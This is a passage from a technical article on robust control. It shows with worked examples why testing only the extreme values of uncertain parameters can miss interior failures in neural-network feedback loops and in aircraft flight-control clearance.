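With a linear controller, θ never multiplies anything that contains θ, so x(k) is affine in θ at every step. The separate vertex check is then exact for any upper or lower limit on x, over any horizon.

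With the ReLU controller π(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 1), the first step gives x(1) = 1 + θ. For θ ≤ 0 the neuron is off, and x(2) = 1 + θ + 1 + θ = 2 + 2θ. For θ > 0 the force is 1 − 4θ, and x(2) = 1 + θ + 1 − 4θ + θ = 2 − 2θ. Both cases together are

x(2) = 2 − 2|θ|.

The two vertex plants end at 1, but the plant with θ = 0 ends at 2. The single ReLU neuron is the only reason that every plant with θ between −0.2 and 0.2 ends above the limit of 1.6.

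A kink causes this failure only if it is sharp enough to reverse the direction in which the state moves with θ. Suppose the slope of the force beyond position 1 is −s instead of −4. For positive θ, x(2) is then 2 + (2 − s)θ. If s is 2 or less, x(2) never falls as θ increases, so its maximum is at θ = 0.5 and the vertex check gives the right answer. Even with the original slope of −4, the check works for a lower limit on x(2). The function 2 − 2|θ| is concave, so its minimum is at a vertex, and a limit that holds at both vertices holds throughout. However, a network with many neurons usually has kinks in both directions, and running only the vertex plants does not show which of them matter.

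### An equilibrium that moves

A constant unknown parameter can also shift the loop's equilibrium, the state at which it comes to rest. In a linear loop, this shift does not affect stability. If x(k+1) = x(k) + Kx(k) + θ, the equilibrium depends on θ, but each step multiplies any deviation from it by 1 + K, whatever θ is. This factor is called the multiplier of the equilibrium, and the equilibrium is stable when the multiplier's absolute value is below 1.

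A network does not have the same slope everywhere. Let θ lie between −2 and 2 in the loop

x(k+1) = x(k) + π(x(k)) + θ,

and let π have slope −3 where |x| is below 0.4 and slope −0.5 elsewhere, with π(0) = 0. Three ReLU neurons are enough for this:

π(x) = 1.2 + 0.5·ReLU(−x − 0.4) − 3·ReLU(x + 0.4) + 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.4).

Such a controller reacts strongly to small errors and weakly to large ones. The loop is at equilibrium where π(x) = −θ. At the vertex θ = 2 this is x = 2, on the shallow part of π, so the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a deviation halves at each step. The vertex θ = −2 behaves symmetrically. Both vertex plants converge from every initial state. At θ = 2, for example, the state eventually reaches 0.4 or above from any start. The next state is then 0.5x + 1, so the state stays in that range and converges to 2.

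For |θ| below 1.2, the resting state is θ/3, which lies on the steep part. The multiplier there is 1 − 3 = −2, so each deviation doubles and changes sign. The equilibrium is therefore unstable for 60 per cent of the parameter interval. At θ = 0, a run that starts at 0.01 goes to −0.02, 0.04, −0.08, 0.16, −0.32 and 0.64, then settles into a permanent oscillation between about 0.67 and −0.67. A simulation that starts exactly at zero would stay there and would not show the instability, even though it uses the right parameter.

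The same design works with tanh. The two-neuron network π(x) = −tanh(2.5x) − 50·tanh(0.01x) has slope −3 at zero and close to −0.5 beyond about x = 1.5. Both vertex plants again have a multiplier of about 0.5, and the equilibrium is unstable for |θ| below about 0.78. As θ decreases from 2, the tanh loop's multiplier falls continuously, to about 0.04 at θ = 1.2 and then past −1 at θ = 0.78, so an engineer who tried a few values near the vertices would notice the trend. The same test would show no trend in the ReLU loop, whose multiplier stays at 0.5 for all θ from 2 down to 1.2 and then jumps to −2.

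Mathematicians studied such jumps in piecewise-smooth maps before anyone applied them to neural controllers. *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps* (2016) defines a border-collision bifurcation as the event in which a changing parameter brings a fixed point onto the boundary between two pieces of the map. A fixed point is an equilibrium in discrete time, and a bifurcation is a change in the pattern of long-run behaviour. *Resonance near Border-Collision Bifurcations in Piecewise-Smooth, Continuous Maps* (2010) distinguishes a fold, where two fixed points meet and vanish, from persistence, where a single fixed point crosses the boundary. The ReLU loop has persistence at θ = 1.2 and θ = −1.2. For two-dimensional maps, *Border Collision Bifurcations in Two Dimensional Piecewise Smooth Maps* describes a fixed point that turns from an attractor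 into a flip saddle, which repels in one direction while the state jumps from side to side. The consequences can be worse than a regular oscillation, since *Simultaneous Border-Collision and Period-Doubling Bifurcations* (2009) notes that such an event can create a chaotic attractor even in a map with one state variable.

In a loop with several states, the multiplier becomes a matrix. If the closed loop is one ReLU network, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) finds its equilibria by listing the regions on which it is affine, x(k+1) = Cx(k) + d, and solving (I − C)x = d in each. A solution inside its region is a stable equilibrium if every eigenvalue of C has absolute value below 1. As θ varies, the equilibrium can move into another region with a different C. Checking the vertex plants tests only the matrices of the regions that contain their equilibria.

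Much of the literature on neural control avoids this problem by assumption. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) assumes π(0) = 0, which makes the origin an equilibrium, and *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) assumes the loop has a single equilibrium at the origin. *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (2021) allows an uncertain parameter but defines stability around the origin, uniformly over all parameter values. These assumptions are reasonable when θ only scales terms that vanish at the origin, as the cart's mass and friction do, but they exclude an unknown slope, wind or sensor offset.

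If the equilibrium does stay at the origin and the network is smooth there, local stability is again a linear question. The network's derivative at the origin is a fixed matrix K, and the engineer has to determine whether A(θ) + B(θ)K is stable for every θ. The vertex check then has the same strengths and weaknesses as for a linear controller, at least for small deviations.

A common way to keep a ReLU network from shifting the equilibrium is to omit biases, the constants that each layer adds. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) restricts its analysis to networks without biases for this reason. Every kink in such a ReLU network passes through the origin, so the equilibrium sits on the boundary of all the regions at once, and there may be no single slope K. The map that halves positive states and multiplies negative ones by −2 has no single slope at the origin, but it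 is stable because a negative state becomes positive after one step and then shrinks. The question is harder with more than one state variable, and *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps* notes that stability in this situation is not elementary.

Another approach is to bound the slope wherever the equilibrium may be. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) uses the fact that ReLU and tanh have an average slope from 0 to 1 between any two inputs, and applies this bound relative to the steady-state input instead of zero. In the three-neuron loop, a bound that allows every slope the network has, from −3 to −0.5, would include the multiplier −2 and so would not certify the family.

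### How many pieces a trajectory can have

In these examples, θ moved the state across one or two kinks. A larger network has many kinks, and the state can cross them many times in a long run. The state x(T) after T steps is a piecewise function of θ, and the number of pieces affects how hard the worst case is to find.

Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, describe each piece of a ReLU network by its activation pattern, which lists the neurons that are on and those that are off. While the pattern stays the same, every neuron acts as either zero or a linear term, so the whole network is one affine map. Each neuron's on or off condition is a linear inequality in the input, so the inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron. A linear plant under a ReLU controller is therefore a piecewise affine system, and *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive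 Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) uses this equivalence to derive stability conditions.

For a run of T steps, the list records every neuron at every step. Between neighbouring kinks in x(T), the list does not change, and the loop behaves as if it had a linear controller with a fixed schedule of gains. If θ enters the plant only as an added term, x(T) is affine in θ on each piece. If θ multiplies the state or the input, each piece is a polynomial in θ, and two pieces meet where some neuron's input, also a polynomial in θ, passes through zero. This is why the branches 2b and 6b − 4b² meet at b = 1.

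Running the loop for longer has much the same effect as making the network deeper. As Vincent and Schwager point out, a ReLU map with N neurons and L layers, applied T times, equals one network with TN neurons and TL layers. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) uses this equivalence in reverse, replacing one pass through a network with six hidden layers with seven passes through a wide network with one hidden layer. It uses this to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a loop ever reaches a target set, even from a single initial state and with one hidden layer. The difficulty comes from the unlimited horizon, since one simulation would decide the question over a fixed number of steps. So for some plants, a requirement with no time limit cannot be decided even at a single vertex.

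*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) proves that a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N linear regions, one for each activation pattern. It also constructs networks whose number of regions multiplies with every layer. A layer can fold its input, as the absolute value |x| folds the number line at zero, so whatever the later layers compute on the folded line appears twice on the original. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) gives the count for this construction with n₀ inputs, width n and depth L as p^(n₀(L−1)), where p is n/n₀ rounded down. With two inputs and width 20, each additional layer multiplies the number of regions by 100. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) has an example with four units per layer and 4^L regions, which arises from applying the same function repeatedly, as a feedback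 loop does.

A loop with two neurons is enough to show this growth in θ. Let

x(k+1) = x(k) + π(x(k)) + θ, π(x) = −3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), x(0) = 1,

with θ between 1 and 2. The right-hand side simplifies to θ − 2|x|, so the loop folds the line at every step. The first two steps give x(1) = θ − 2 and x(2) = 3θ − 4, both affine. The third gives x(3) = θ − 2|3θ − 4|, which has two pieces and peaks at θ = 4/3. From then on each step doubles the number, so x(T) has 2^(T−2) pieces: 8 after five steps, 256 after ten and 262,144 after twenty.

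From the third step on, the state stays at −1 for θ = 1 and at −2 for θ = 2. As θ increases from 1 to 2, x(10) rises above zero 128 times. A requirement that x(10) stay below zero would therefore hold at both vertices but fail for about half of the values between them. This loop is an extreme example. Its resting state at −θ has multiplier 2, so a stability check at either vertex would reject it, and testing one or two random interior values of θ would probably reveal the violation.

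Trained networks may not come near such counts. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that each layer can only subdivide the regions of the previous one, so the number of regions never falls with depth. But it grows exponentially only if every layer multiplies it by at least some fixed factor greater than one. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, find that ordinary networks do not do this. They prove that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a one-dimensional curve is proportional to the number of neurons. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions along lines through the input space. The count started close to the number of neurons and stayed within a small constant factor of it throughout training.

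Hanin and Rolnick also took a network that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons and added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights. Most of the linear pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that their own constructions are not isolated cases, because small enough changes to the weights preserve every linear region. The two findings are compatible, since those changes may have to be far smaller than 0.1.

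The result on curves is directly relevant when only one parameter is uncertain. If the plant is affine in θ and starts from a known state, its possible states after one step lie on a straight segment, and these are the network's possible inputs at the second step. If the controller resembles a random network, a few dozen neurons would then produce at most a few dozen kinks along that segment. The theorem does not cover later steps, because they reuse the same weights, whereas a random deep network has new random weights in each layer.

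Measured counts for repeated maps fall between the two extremes. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to imitate one time step of a van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two states. The one-step map has 248 regions and the ten-step map has 33,946, about 137 times as many. Vincent and Schwager had suggested that the number of patterns is roughly the number of neurons raised to the number of inputs. Ten steps use ten times as many neurons, so with two inputs this estimate gives a hundred times as many regions, fairly close to the oscillator's increase. Their own pendulum model, with 12 neurons, has only 2,781 regions over 50 steps. These are regions of initial states, not parameters, but a constant θ would enter the same calculation as one more state that never changes.

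Even a moderate number of pieces adds computation for exact methods. Kochdumper and colleagues report that the exact output set of a ReLU network with v neurons can consist of up to 2^v convex pieces. In early tools for neural feedback loops, the number of coexisting sets grew so quickly over time that the tools had to merge them, often with large errors. But the separate vertex check can fail even when these counts are small, as it did for x(2) = 2 − 2|θ|, which has two pieces.

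### When the network's input depends on the parameter

So far the network's input has been the state. Many controllers instead receive measurements y = h(x, θ), and the unknown parameter may affect the sensor as well as the plant. If it does, π(h(x, θ)) is no longer constant at a fixed state, and the next state may not be affine in θ even after one step.

Suppose that a motor and a position sensor share a power supply whose voltage is off by an unknown factor b between 0.5 and 1.5. The motor's force and the sensor's reading both scale with b, so the loop becomes

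x(k+1) = x(k) + b·π(b·x(k)).

Take π(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 1) again, and start at x(0) = 1, where the sensor reads b. The next state is 1 + b if b ≤ 1 and 1 + 5b − 4b² if b > 1. It equals 1.5 at b = 0.5, 2 at b = 1 and −0.5 at b = 1.5. After this one step, an upper limit of 1.6 holds at both vertices, b = 0.5 and b = 1.5, but fails for b between 0.6 and about 1.116, which is more than half of the interval.

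This failure is more serious than the two-step one because the state 2 lies outside the convex hull of the vertex plants' next states, so a one-step bound built from the vertices would miss it. Checking a shared certificate only at the vertices is also unjustified, since V(f(x, π(h(x, θ)), θ)) need not be convex in θ even if V is convex and the plant is affine in θ.

A ReLU or tanh controller can break the argument only if its measurement depends on θ, however complex that measurement is. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) analyses an aeroplane that steers along a runway using images from a camera on its wing. One network approximates the image that the camera would record in each state, a second computes the rudder angle from the image, and a third predicts the motion. Together they form a single ReLU network with 93,298 regions over the range of positions and headings studied,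 and listing them took 44 hours. The rudder angle is still a function of the state alone. In the underlying equations, the aeroplane's sideways velocity and rate of turn are both proportional to its speed, so if the speed were uncertain, both would still be affine in it at any fixed state. An uncertain camera angle would change the image and therefore the rudder command, so checking the vertices of the camera angle's range would not bound the next state.

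The same applies when engineers give the network an estimate of θ, such as a measured payload mass, so that it can adapt. If the estimate follows the true value, the control input varies with θ even when the state is fixed. Even a linear controller whose gain is affine in θ then produces a product of parameters, and a network adds kinks or curvature to that product.

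## How do nonlinear plants and non-convex requirements break it?

The plant or the safety requirement alone can make a vertex check fail. A physical parameter may enter the plant's equations non-affinely, the motion may oscillate, or the set of safe states may not be convex. The examples below use simple controllers or none. A ReLU or tanh network would add its own kinks or curvature.

### One length, two coefficients

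Mass usually appears as 1/m, which can itself serve as the parameter if mass appears in no other form, as with the cart. The difficulty starts when one parameter enters through two different functions. The length of a pendulum does this. The model in Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, is, apart from a factor for the strength of the motor,

φ″ = (g/L) sin φ − (b/(mL²)) φ′ + u/(mL²),

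where φ is the angle from upright, L the length, b the friction and u the motor's torque. Gravity contributes 1/L, while friction and torque contribute 1/L².

Suppose L lies between 0.5 and 1 metre, and write p = 1/L and q = 1/L². The equation is affine in the pair (p, q), but real pendulums lie only on the curve q = p² from (1, 1) to (2, 4). The straight segment between those two points misses every pendulum of intermediate length. Testing only L = 0.5 and L = 1 can therefore miss the largest acceleration, even at a single instant. For example, a pendulum about 18° from upright, where g sin φ = 3, momentarily at rest and with u/m = −1, has angular acceleration 3p − p². This is 2 at both ends of the range but 2.25 at L = 2/3. The one-step bound and the shared certificate remain valid with a neural controller as long as the plant is affine in θ, but this plant is not affine in L, so they are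 also no longer justified.

A common fix is to let p and q vary independently, p over [1, 2] and q over [1, 4]. The resulting box contains the whole curve, so a proof that holds for the box holds for every real pendulum. But the box also includes the corner (1, 4), which matches no real pendulum because its gravity term corresponds to a length of one metre and its motor term to a length of half a metre.

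The false corner can fail a test that every real pendulum passes. If a motor pushes a hanging pendulum with a constant torque u/m = 3, the pendulum comes to rest where gravity balances the motor, at an angle from the vertical whose sine is 0.306·q/p. For real pendulums q/p = 1/L is at most 2, so none rests more than 38° from the vertical. At the false corner (1, 4), the formula gives a sine of 1.22, which is impossible. The motor's torque exceeds gravity's at every angle there, so the pendulum never comes to rest.

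The opposite corner, (2, 1), gives a false failure when the pendulum has to balance upright. If the controller responds to small angles with u/m = −15φ plus some damping, the upright position is stable when 15q > 9.81p. This holds for every real length up to 1.5 metres, but at (2, 1) it would require 15 to exceed 19.6. An engineer who trusted this corner would reject a controller that works for the whole family. That mistake is safer than missing an interior failure, though it can be expensive.

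Control engineers call this excess over-bounding. Sadeghzadeh, Sharif and Tóth (2020), in *Affine Linear Parameter-Varying Embedding of Nonlinear Models with Improved Accuracy*, describe how it arises when engineers rewrite a nonlinear plant as an affine model. The new parameters are functions of the same few variables, but the model lets them vary independently, so its solutions include trajectories the plant cannot produce as well as all the real ones. A controller designed for the model has to stabilise the extra trajectories too, which can worsen its performance or leave no feasible design. Models of mechanical and chemical plants often contain ratios or exponentials, and replacing these with new parameters at least doubles the number of parameters. In most design methods, the number of matrix inequalities grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

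Their remedy is to choose better coordinates. They sample typical operating data, find the few directions in which the plant's equations vary most, and rotate the box to fit the samples as tightly as possible. For the pendulum, a thin rectangle with one side along the segment from (1, 1) to (2, 4) contains the whole curve. Its area is 0.25, compared with 3 for the original box. Its two new corners, (1.075, 0.975) and (2.075, 3.975), still don't correspond to real pendulums, but they pass both tests above. In higher dimensions, the method can also drop the less important directions to save parameters, but the model is then only an approximation, so a proof about it no longer automatically applies to the plant.

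### When a parameter becomes a phase

Even when the equations of motion are affine in a parameter, the state at a later time may not be. A frictionless mass on a spring obeys x″ = −ω²x, which is affine in ω². If the mass is released from rest at x = 1, its position at time t is cos(ωt), so ω determines how many cycles it has completed by then.

Suppose ω lies between 2.1π and 2.3π. At t = 10, the slowest mass has completed ten and a half cycles and the fastest eleven and a half, so both are at −1. The mass with ω = 2.2π has completed exactly eleven and is at +1. Both vertex plants satisfy the requirement x(10) ≤ 0.5 by a wide margin, but the plants with ω in the middle third of the interval violate it.

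Measuring ω more precisely only delays the problem to a longer horizon. The phases at time t spread over a range equal to the width of the frequency interval times t, so they cover a full cycle once the width reaches 2π/t. That width is about 9 per cent of ω at t = 10, 0.9 per cent at t = 100 and 0.09 per cent at t = 1,000. For example, with ω between 2.11π and 2.13π, the two ends are again at −1 and the middle at +1 when t = 100.

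The same effect is harmless over short horizons. If the phases spread over less than a full cycle, an interior plant can exceed the higher vertex value by at most 1 − cos(s/2), where s is the spread in radians. This bound is about 0.004 for the original interval at t = 0.3.

Damping also helps, because a stable loop's oscillation dies away. If the amplitude decays as e^(−0.1t), the values at t = 10 shrink to −0.37 and +0.37, which is still a large difference. If it decays as e^(−t), they are too small to matter. The loops at risk are those that oscillate through many cycles before they settle.

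When the limit applies also matters. The undamped mass returns to +1 once per cycle whatever its frequency, so it would violate a limit of 0.5 over the whole run at every vertex, and the engineer would notice. A vertex check can miss the peak if the requirement applies only at particular times, and such requirements are common. For example, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) includes a pendulum benchmark that restricts the angle only from half a second to one second after the start. Docking manoeuvres and moving obstacles also impose timed requirements.

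### Safe on both sides of an obstacle

Checking the vertices can fail even for a plant that is affine in θ and runs for one step, if the requirement is to avoid an obstacle. Suppose a vehicle starts at (0, 0), and an unknown crosswind θ between −1 and 1 carries it to (1, θ). A post occupies the square with x between 0.7 and 1.3 and y between −0.3 and 0.3. At the vertices θ = −1 and θ = 1, the vehicle ends at (1, −1) and (1, 1), well clear of the post, but for every θ from −0.3 to 0.3 it ends inside the post.

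Here the safe set is the plane minus the post, which is not convex. The safe set for the wall at position 10 was everything on one side of the wall, which is convex, as is the inside of a straight corridor. Any function c that is positive inside the post and at most zero outside has a non-convex zero-sublevel set, so it cannot be quasi-convex. The engineer can make the requirement convex by requiring every vehicle to pass above the post, but the plant with θ = −1 immediately fails this stricter requirement.

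If the plant and controller are continuous and two vertex plants are on opposite sides of an obstacle at the same time, a plant between them may collide with it. The position at that time changes continuously with θ, so some plant between the two must be on the obstacle's centre line. That plant may be in front of the obstacle, beyond it or inside it, and the vertex runs do not show which.

In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of ten neurons to steer a ground robot around a square obstacle at the origin. Their example varies the robot's starting position, within a unit square centred at (−5, 0), instead of a plant parameter. The robot passes above the obstacle from some starting points and below it from others, without hitting it. A forward analysis that used one convex set per time step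 could not prove the loop safe, because each set had to span both groups of trajectories and so covered the obstacle between them. When the starting square was moved up to (−5, 1), every trajectory went above the obstacle and the same analysis succeeded.

Convexity thus produces opposite errors depending on how an engineer uses it. The convex enclosure raises a false alarm because it includes the gap between the two groups, while checking the vertices separately can miss a real collision because it does not examine the gap.

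To prove the robot safe, Rober and colleagues worked backwards from the obstacle. They enclosed the states from which the network would steer the robot into it within a given number of steps, and none of those enclosures touched the starting square. This took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the forward computation. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses backward sets, alongside forward ones. It notes that no scalable algorithm computes backward sets directly for nonlinear plants, so it bounds them by minimising and maximising each coordinate.

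A second version of the robot shows that the choice of units can make a requirement non-convex. This network outputs a heading between 0 and 2π, and both ends of that range point right. The intended heading is close to 0 just above the horizontal axis and close to 2π just below it. Both headings are safe when the robot is to the right of the obstacle. But a ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between them it has to output π, which sends the robot left, into the obstacle. Simulated samples confirmed this. The robot was still safe from its original starting square, which is on the other side of the obstacle. Rober and colleagues say that using headings from −π to π would have moved the fault to that side and made the system unsafe.

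### Lyapunov functions with dents

Non-convexity can also break the vertex test of a shared certificate V. In discrete time, the test confirms that each vertex plant moves from the current state x into the set where V is below V(x). With one parameter and an affine plant, the other possible next states lie on the segment between the two vertex plants' next states, and that segment is guaranteed to stay in the set only if the set is convex.

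Quadratic functions have convex sublevel sets, but a function that a network has learned may not. Consider

V(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² + 24x₁²x₂²,

which is positive away from the origin and grows in every direction. Along the diagonals it grows faster, so its sublevel sets have dents there. Suppose the plant moves from (1.2, 0) to (1 − θ, θ), with θ between 0 and 1. V starts at 1.44 and falls to 1 at both vertices. At θ = 0.5 the next state is (0.5, 0.5), where V is 2. The vertex test therefore accepts V although it rises for an interior plant. That plant may still be stable, but V does not prove it.

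The conditions on V are weaker in continuous time because the test uses dV/dt, the slope of V at the current state multiplied by the plant's velocity. The slope is fixed at a given state, so if the plant is affine in θ, dV/dt is too, whatever the shape of V. This advantage disappears if V depends on θ.

Niloy and colleagues train such a function for plants whose parameter θ changes during the run and can be measured. They use V = xᵀ(wwᵀ + εI)x, where ε is a small positive constant and the vector w is the output of a tanh network that takes x and θ as inputs. The decrease condition is affine in the rate at which θ changes, so they test that rate only at the vertices of its range. For θ itself, they search for violations by gradient ascent over x and θ together instead of relying on vertices.

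They also need the largest value of V over all θ to define the region where the certificate is meant to hold. They approximate it with a uniform grid of 10 values of θ for a pendulum and 27 for a quadrotor (three values for each of three disturbance forces, in every combination). They consider this fine enough because there is a fixed limit on how fast V can change with θ. But V could still peak between grid points, by an amount that depends on that limit and the grid spacing, so the grid alone doesn't prove a bound. They describe their evaluation as empirical. About 1 per cent of a million adversarial samples per system violated the decrease condition, although every simulated trajectory converged.

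### How tools enclose a curved plant

Verification tools handle nonlinear plants by replacing each curved term with a simpler set that contains it. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) surveys these methods and lists Taylor models, Bernstein polynomials, polynomial zonotopes and inclusion functions. Polyhedral enclosures are another option, and they show most directly how a tool can recover the convexity that a curved plant lacks.

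*Polyhedral Enclosures* first breaks the plant's equations into functions of one variable joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, the horizontal speed of a car, v·cos ψ, splits into v and cos ψ. The algorithm then cuts each function's input range where the curvature changes sign, so each piece is convex or concave. A convex piece lies below its chords and above its tangents, so the algorithm uses chords as upper bounds and tangents as lower bounds, and does the reverse for a concave piece.

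The pendulum's two coefficients give a small example. On the interval from 1 to 2, the curve q = p² lies below the chord from (1, 1) to (2, 4) and above the tangents at its two ends, which meet at (1.5, 2). These three points are the corners of the enclosing triangle, which has the same area as the tilted rectangle and one fewer vertex. Adding a breakpoint at p = 1.5 replaces the triangle with two smaller ones and cuts the total area to a quarter. Their union is not convex, so it can follow the curve more closely than any convex enclosure.

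To combine the pieces, the algorithm stores a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid. For a sum, it adds the bounds. For a product, it can multiply the extreme values on each grid cell and keep the loosest result wherever cells meet. A tighter method, the McCormick envelope, uses inequalities such as (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, where a and c are the lower limits of x and y. Expanding this gives xy ≥ ay + cx − ac, a linear lower bound on the product. On five steps of the car benchmark, the envelope reduced the volume of the final enclosure by 56 per cent but raised the computing time from about 20 to 24 seconds.

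The algorithm then divides the grid into simplices and interpolates the bounds linearly on each one. Unlike tests of the plant at the grid points, these bounds also hold between the points. Finally, the algorithm encodes the enclosures and the ReLU network together as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables select the active simplex and switch uncertain neurons on or off. An optimiser minimises and maximises each coordinate of the next state, and the results form a box for the next step.

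The published method covers sets of initial states and disturbances, but its description doesn't mention unknown plant parameters. A constant parameter can be added as a state that never changes, and 1/L² is then one more nonlinear term to enclose. Encoding several steps in one program keeps the parameter constant across those steps, unlike computing separate one-step bounds, but it takes longer. For 50 steps of the car, with ten steps per program, the method took about 66 minutes, while OVERTVerify, an earlier and more precise tool, took about four and a half hours. The method's result was about 60 per cent looser than OVERTVerify's. The implementation accepts only ReLU controllers.

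CLIPPER, the newer tool in *Closing the Loop*, simplifies the enclosure further so that it works with the fast bounding methods for neural networks. It replaces the many-sided upper surface over a whole box with a single plane. Given the plane's slope, it finds the necessary height by comparing the plane with the stored values at the grid points alone. This vertex check is valid because the difference between the surface and the plane is affine on each simplex, so its extremes are at the corners. If the single plane is too loose, the tool splits the box along a grid line and fits a new plane to each part.

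The enclosure achieves that validity by covering more than the exact set, and the tool has to keep this excess small. In the examples above, the engineer can also restore convexity by changing the parameters, the horizon, the requirement or the certificate.

| Cause | Smallest example | What would restore convexity |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter enters through two functions | 1/L and 1/L² for L from 0.5 to 1 | Independent coordinates p and q, in a tight polytope that contains the curve q = p² |
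| Oscillation turns the parameter into a phase | cos(10ω) for ω from 2.1π to 2.3π | A horizon or range short enough that no peak lies between the vertex phases |
| The safe set has a hole | Next position (1, θ), with a post around (1, 0) | A requirement that every plant pass on the same side |
| The Lyapunov function has non-convex sublevel sets, in discrete time | V = x₁² + x₂² + 24x₁²x₂², next state (1 − θ, θ) | A convex V, such as a quadratic function |

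## Has the worst case been found inside the parameter set in practice?

The worst case has been found inside the parameter set, at least in computer models of aircraft. For one Harrier flight controller, researchers found the smallest stability margin inside the parameter box at three of seven flight speeds. But where the studies allow a comparison, the interior cases seem to have been only slightly worse than the vertices. Some of the larger failures that better searches uncovered had other causes.

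### How industry tested the extremes

Many fighter aircraft are unstable without their controllers, so before an aircraft flies, its manufacturer must show that the controller works under all expected conditions, a process called clearance. In *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using µ-Analysis Techniques*, Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen describe how European industry did this in the early 2000s. Engineers chose a grid of flight conditions and, at each one, tested every combination of extreme parameter values. This method could miss the worst case if the worst parameter values lay between the extremes or the worst flight condition lay between grid points. Only the first kind of miss would show that checking the vertices is not enough.

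In 1999 GARTEUR, a European group for aeronautical research, set up a project to find better methods. According to *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* by Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, all the main European airframe manufacturers took an active part. Most of the studies below come from that project and rely mainly on two tests.

To find the stability margin, engineers cut the loop at one actuator or sensor and calculate how much the signal's strength and phase could change there before the aircraft became unstable. When parameters are uncertain, the loop must tolerate a 4.5-decibel change in strength (a factor of about 1.7) along with some change in phase. Several studies scale the result so that 1 just meets the requirement and anything lower violates it.

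The eigenvalue test limits how fast the aircraft may diverge from steady flight. For example, a deviation that grows without oscillating must take at least seven seconds to double.

### The Harrier's interior worst case

Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen studied a research Harrier, a jet that can take off and land vertically, at seven speeds from 200 knots down to hover. Its pitch controller was a classical design, and five parameters were uncertain, which gives 32 vertices. They compared these vertices with µ-analysis, which calculates how far the parameters of a linear model can move from their nominal values before the loop violates a requirement. Computing µ exactly is NP-hard, so software computes an upper bound, which gives a guarantee for the whole parameter box, and a lower bound, which comes with a specific parameter combination that violates the requirement.

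At 110, 90 and 60 knots, the parameter values that gave the smallest stability margin were not at a vertex. The table gives the result for 110 knots, with each parameter scaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Parameter | Range | Worst vertex | Worst case from µ-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch damping | ±20% | 1 | 0.98 |
| Pitch stiffness | ±20% | 1 | 0.998 |
| Tailplane effectiveness | ±20% | 1 | 1 |
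| Pitch moment of inertia | 56,887 to 69,529 kg m² | −1 | 0.09 |
| Centre-of-gravity position | 1.72% to 11.7% of the mean wing chord | 1 | 0.14 |

The three aerodynamic parameters are almost at their vertex values, but the moment of inertia and the centre of gravity are near the middle of their ranges.

An interior value alone proves little, because a search can return almost any value for a parameter that has no effect. Mannchen, Bates and Postlethwaite found an example in a model of a civil transport aircraft, described in *Worst-Case Uncertain Parameter Combinations for Flight Control Systems Analysis* (2002). They reduced the model's fifteen uncertain parameters to nine, and the worst case had eight of those at or near a limit and the ninth at −0.31. When they varied the ninth by hand, the eigenvalues hardly changed. On the Harrier, a sensitivity calculation ruled out this explanation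 by ranking the centre of gravity and the moment of inertia second and third in importance among the five parameters.

The effect on the margin seems to have been small. Bates and colleagues plot the interior case closer to the forbidden region than any vertex, but they do not report that it enters the region or quantify the difference. The vertex check was therefore too optimistic at three speeds, but this comparison does not show that the check cleared an aircraft it should have rejected.

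The µ calculation can also miss the true worst case. On the same Harrier model, Mannchen and Bates found in *Improved Computation of Mixed µ Bounds for Flight Control Law Analysis* that a grid of 100 frequencies gave a lower peak than a grid of 50, because none of the 100 fell as close to the critical frequency. But an interior point that is worse than all 32 vertices still refutes the assumption that the worst case is at a vertex, even if it isn't the worst point in the box.

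The linear model raises a more serious doubt because it ignores how the linearisation changes with the parameters. In validation runs, it matched the full nonlinear simulation well at nominal parameter values but less well at random ones.

Checking the vertices was accurate enough for the eigenvalue test. The Harrier passed at all seven speeds, and the vertex check and µ analysis gave almost identical results. At 200 knots, every parameter in the µ worst case was within 0.04 of its value at the worst vertex, and the real part of the least stable pair of eigenvalues differed by less than 0.0002.

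Other differences between methods can easily look like the effect of a worst case inside the parameter set. When Bates and colleagues varied gain and phase in all loops at once at 90 knots, µ-analysis gave margins of 13.97 decibels and 37.9°, compared with 15.5 decibels and 41.2° from the industrial method. They attribute the gap to their test allowing different offsets in each loop and using a slightly larger forbidden region. At 150 knots, changing the shape of the region alone lowered both margins by 7 to 8 per cent, nearly as much as the 8 to 10 per cent gap at 90 knots.

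### Failures outside the tested box

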